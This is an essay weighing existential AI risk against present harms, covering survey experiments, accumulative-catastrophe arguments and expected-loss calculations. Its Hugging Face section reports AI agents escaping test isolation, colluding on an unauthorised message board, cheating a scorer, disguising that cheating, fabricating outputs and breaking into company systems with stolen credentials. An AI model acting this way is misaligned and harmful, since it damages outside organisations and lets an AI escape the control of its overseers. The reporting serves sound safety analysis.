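That last example is out of date. New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at the largest models, and the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers can evidently attend to both kinds of danger. But nobody knows which laws they would have passed without the extinction debate, so these examples can't show that the debate took no attention away from other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues mostly establish that the critics have not demonstrated a distraction, which is weaker than showing that there is none, and they concede that there may be some. For example, a developer worried about prejudice might spend its money on cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

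Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. That affiliation is worth disclosing, but the paper's argument, like Nature's, should be judged on its premises.

### What survey experiments can and cannot show

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

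Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the subject would vary. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

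The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
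| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 in the last row looks like a distraction effect. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

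This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about deepfakes or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about competition for resources, because the ratings didn't force anyone to choose. A participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a research council that spends £3 million of a £10 million fund on loss of control has £7 million left for everything else, unless the warnings persuaded the government to enlarge the fund. A public survey cannot show whether the warnings diverted money or attracted more of it, which bills a legislature dropped for lack of time, or which experts a minister chose to see.

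*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of September 2026, treats the experiments as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harms, but regards its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found AI ethics organisations were still receiving money as concern about extinction grew, but it is harder to tell whether they received as much as they otherwise would have.

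Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract people from near-term dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Most of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise people, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work. If they are right, any distraction is more likely to affect officials and funders, whom neither study sampled.

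### One decisive catastrophe or many accumulating harms

Work on present harms may also help prevent catastrophe, in which case the two compete less than the critics suppose. Brauner and Chan made this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME in August 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answer was the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly.

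The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed this idea in the most detail, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has a single source, such as a superhuman system that seizes the resources it needs for some goal. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

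She illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made people unsure what to believe. Criminals get into homes through connected appliances. Governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and trading programs have made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because official information is no longer trusted, governments cannot restore order or cooperate with one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

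People who study present harms already work on most of the ingredients of catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's account, and several of these ingredients are forms of misuse. The account's main attraction is that someone who investigates surveillance or propaganda would also be working against a possible route to catastrophe. On her view, Hinton was wrong to tell CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

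Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that past societies were far less connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This explains why a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, partly because connected laboratories shared what they knew about the virus. Her story also depends on power being cut off on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. That is much more than the "modest perturbation" she says could topple a sufficiently fragile system. The story is therefore better evidence that harms could build up to a catastrophe than that they could lead to extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading.

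Another objection is that no one could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would ignore it. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would oversee the development of the most advanced AI. So far she has no measure of how close a society is to the threshold, so it is hard to test whether the harms are accumulating or people are adapting to them.

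### Near-term AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that such AI could be a "risk factor", a term they borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it doesn't threaten humanity's existence by itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could push them to use nuclear weapons or to develop worse ones.

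One of the paths they trace runs from social media to pandemics. A company earns money from advertising, so it trains its software to select posts that keep people looking. Posts that make people angry do this well, so the software promotes them. People become more divided and see more false information, and some stop trusting public bodies. When a new disease arrives, fewer people wear masks, stay at home or accept a vaccine, and more of them die. No step requires the software to be intelligent or have aims of its own.

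The arithmetic is simple. For any one disaster,

chance of catastrophe = chance of the disaster × chance of never recovering from it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a terrible pandemic this century and, if one happened, a one in 1,000 chance that humanity would never recover. The chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic is then one in 10,000. If distrust caused by misinformation doubles the chance of never recovering, the risk rises to two in 10,000. If malicious users with AI also double the chance of the pandemic, it rises to four in 10,000. Because the two effects multiply, reducing either misuse or misinformation would also make the other less dangerous.

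The evidence gets weaker further along the path from misinformation to catastrophe. Misinformation about vaccines circulated on social media during COVID-19, and it is reasonable to think that it cost lives. There is no comparable evidence that distrust could turn a pandemic into the end of civilisation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that such paths exist. They accept that AI could also help people respond to disasters, and do not try to estimate the net effect. A chatbot that patiently answers a worried parent's questions about a vaccine would count as a benefit.

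Some people go further and conclude that we have little need to study superhuman AI. On this view, every path to catastrophe involves some human failing, such as greed, carelessness or malice, which we have good reason to correct anyway. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They reply that if any bad decision counts as a failing, its conclusion is only that people should avoid bad decisions. Finding out which decisions matter most would require studying the catastrophes.

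### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. A research model used only internally was responsible for most of the activity.

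The fullest outside account comes from three investigators, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the same title that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and did not pay them. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but excluded how well the safeguards worked and the extent of the damage.

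Each agent had a hacking exercise to solve in its own closed environment. On 8 July one agent set up an unauthorised message board after concluding that it could not solve its exercise legitimately. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and together they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They mistakenly thought the automatic scorer might fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look honest.

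The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others sought solutions to particular exercises, or login details and computing resources for the group to share. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

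Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached the systems that run Hugging Face's service, internal login details, a database, and five customer datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it sent to users, but Dubach points out that the agents may still have been able to make one.

The agents found weaknesses, used login details that were not theirs, went deeper into a real company's network and divided the work among themselves, all without a malicious user directing them. Nobody approved the attack, whereas people still approved the important steps when the Chinese group used Claude for espionage in 2025.

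The break-in gives some support to the argument that agents with harmless goals will seek resources. The agents sought Hugging Face's login details, which nobody had offered them, because the details were useful. But the same argument implies that agents will avoid being switched off, and some of these agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. They may have treated the goal as shared, so that it didn't matter which of them reached it. Such a group could resist being shut down even if each member was willing to stop, but the transcripts don't show whether it would.

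The break-in is poor evidence about extinction risk, because the agents broke in to score well on a test. The investigators found fabricated outputs in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, but the ones they saw were tests that anyone would easily notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Nothing in the findings suggests the agents sought lasting control over anyone. They were also running with reduced safeguards on a test that asked them to hack, so they may have been more likely to break in than an agent that manages somebody's calendar.

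It is more informative about a common reassurance, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, offered a version in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. People did eventually notice these agents. But Greenblatt reports, from a presentation by OpenAI, that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of the company's own systems continued after 13 July. Two months is a long time for a leading laboratory to let this activity continue, and these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

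### Ranking the dangers by expected loss

A common way to compare a likely harm with an unlikely catastrophe is to multiply the probability of each by the damage it would do. The result is the expected loss. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Bostrom's argument that even a very improbable catastrophe can be extremely valuable to prevent if the loss would be large enough. But someone deciding where to spend money also needs to know how much of each risk the money would remove:

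expected lives saved = probability × lives at stake × share of the risk removed

Suppose a foundation has one grant to give. It can pay for work to stop criminals from using AI to attack hospitals and power supplies, or for work to prevent loss of control over AI. All the numbers are invented. There is a 50 per cent chance that such attacks will kill 100,000 people over the next 20 years, and the grant would remove a fifth of that risk. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that loss of control will kill all 8 billion people alive, and the grant would remove a thousandth of that risk, because nobody is sure what would help.

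The expected loss from extinction is 8 million lives, 160 times the 50,000 from the attacks. But the grant would do slightly more good if spent against the attacks, as the first row shows.

| Assumptions | Lives saved: attacks | Lives saved: extinction | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,000 | 8,000 | Attacks |
| The chance of extinction is 1%, not 0.1% | 10,000 | 80,000 | Extinction |
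| The chance is 0.1%, but 80 billion future people also count | 10,000 | 88,000 | Extinction |
| Future people count, but the grant removes only a ten-thousandth of the extinction risk | 10,000 | 8,800 | Attacks |

A tenfold change in any one of these assumptions is enough to reverse the ranking, and informed people disagree about each by more than that. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI. Others consider the chance negligible.

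How much future generations matter is a moral question that no experiment can answer. Some philosophers think that preventing a happy life from existing is a loss comparable to a death. Others think that people who will never exist cannot lose anything, so extinction is terrible because of what it does to those who are alive. Someone who holds the second view can still rank extinction first, as the second row shows, but needs a higher probability of extinction or a more effective grant to justify that ranking.

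Kasirzadeh's argument would raise the estimated value of the grant against the attacks. If the attacks also raised the overall chance of a permanent collapse by one in 100,000, and a collapse were counted as equal to extinction, they would add 80,000 lives to the expected loss. Preventing a fifth of that would save 16,000 lives, raising the grant's expected benefit from 10,000 lives to 26,000, most of it from preventing a catastrophe.

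Experts don't agree on a ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of them, which is only about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone had chosen at random. The five-year period also favours misuse over dangers that people expect later.

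### Objections to multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for a problem with the view that any tiny probability matters if the stakes are high enough. On that view, a stranger could take your wallet by claiming that he will otherwise destroy a trillion lives. You are almost certain he is lying, but the tiny chance that he isn't, multiplied by a trillion lives, may still outweigh the value of the wallet. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that it hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

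His answer works for the chance of extinction but not for the chance that a given grant will prevent it. In the first row of the table, that chance is 0.1 per cent of a thousandth, or one in a million. With 80 trillion future people, a chance of one in a billion would still easily outweigh the attacks. Anyone who can raise the assumed number of future people can win every argument about how to spend money, and no evidence could make them lower it.

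The probabilities are also largely guesswork. Price replies that this is a matter of degree, since the Challenger engineers also made their estimate without a long record of launches. His example shows that such judgments can be both useful and unreliable. NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of 1,000. The engineers were about right, as two shuttles were lost in 135 flights. We won't be able to check estimates of extinction risk against a similar record in time for the result to be useful.

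Well-meant work can also increase the risk. Nature's editors feared that talk of doom would speed up an arms race, and if governments slowed AI development, AI that could prevent a pandemic might arrive too late. In the table, a grant that was equally likely to remove or add a thousandth of the extinction risk would save nobody on average. This is less of a problem with the attacks on hospitals, because one can count the break-ins before and after a grant to find out whether the money helped.

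These objections are serious, but a foundation that refuses to multiply still has to decide where its money goes. As Price says, doing nothing is one of the options, and a foundation that ignores extinction because the numbers are uncertain has in effect treated its probability as zero. It is more sensible to distrust any ranking that depends on a single guess, and to spread the money. The first few researchers on a neglected problem will probably achieve more than the next few on a crowded one, so dividing a budget can be better than giving all of it to the danger that ranks slightly higher.

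### Policies that serve both concerns, and policies that don't

Some measures are worthwhile whichever danger comes first. Fixing security flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use would hinder both a ransomware gang and an AI agent that had escaped from a test. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps stop dangerous orders, whether a person or an AI places them. Guarding a model's weights keeps thieves from stealing the model and could also keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. Companies that must report serious incidents will report both a customer's attack on a hospital and attacks that agents launch on their own.

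The Hugging Face case suggests measures that the debate about misuse tends to neglect. Most safeguards take effect when a customer uses a product, but the model chiefly responsible for the break-in had no customers. Monitoring AI agents inside the laboratory, and giving outside investigators more than six days and a wider remit, would help against loss of control. These measures would also catch an employee who misused an unreleased model.

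Other policies require a choice between the two concerns. A halt to the development of more powerful systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would not help the victims of today's models and would use up a great deal of diplomatic effort. Checking every user's identity and reading every conversation would catch more malicious users, but it would also help build the surveillance that Kasirzadeh lists among the accumulating harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that a repressive regime that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

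Limits on open-weight models are the hardest case. They would delay misuse but also leave the best models with a few companies, and in Kasirzadeh's story the concentration of AI in a few conglomerates helps weaken society before the collapse. Among the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the centralisation of power was the second most common worry, at 23.5 per cent, after weapons and cyberattacks. Closing the weights would reduce the first danger but increase the second. People who agree that catastrophe should come before present harms could therefore still vote differently on these limits.

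Nobody can recall published weights, so it makes sense to delay publishing them when a model's abilities are new and nobody has tested them properly. This is a weaker reason to withhold a model when anyone can already download equally capable ones, because withholding it then protects almost no one while the companies keep their power.
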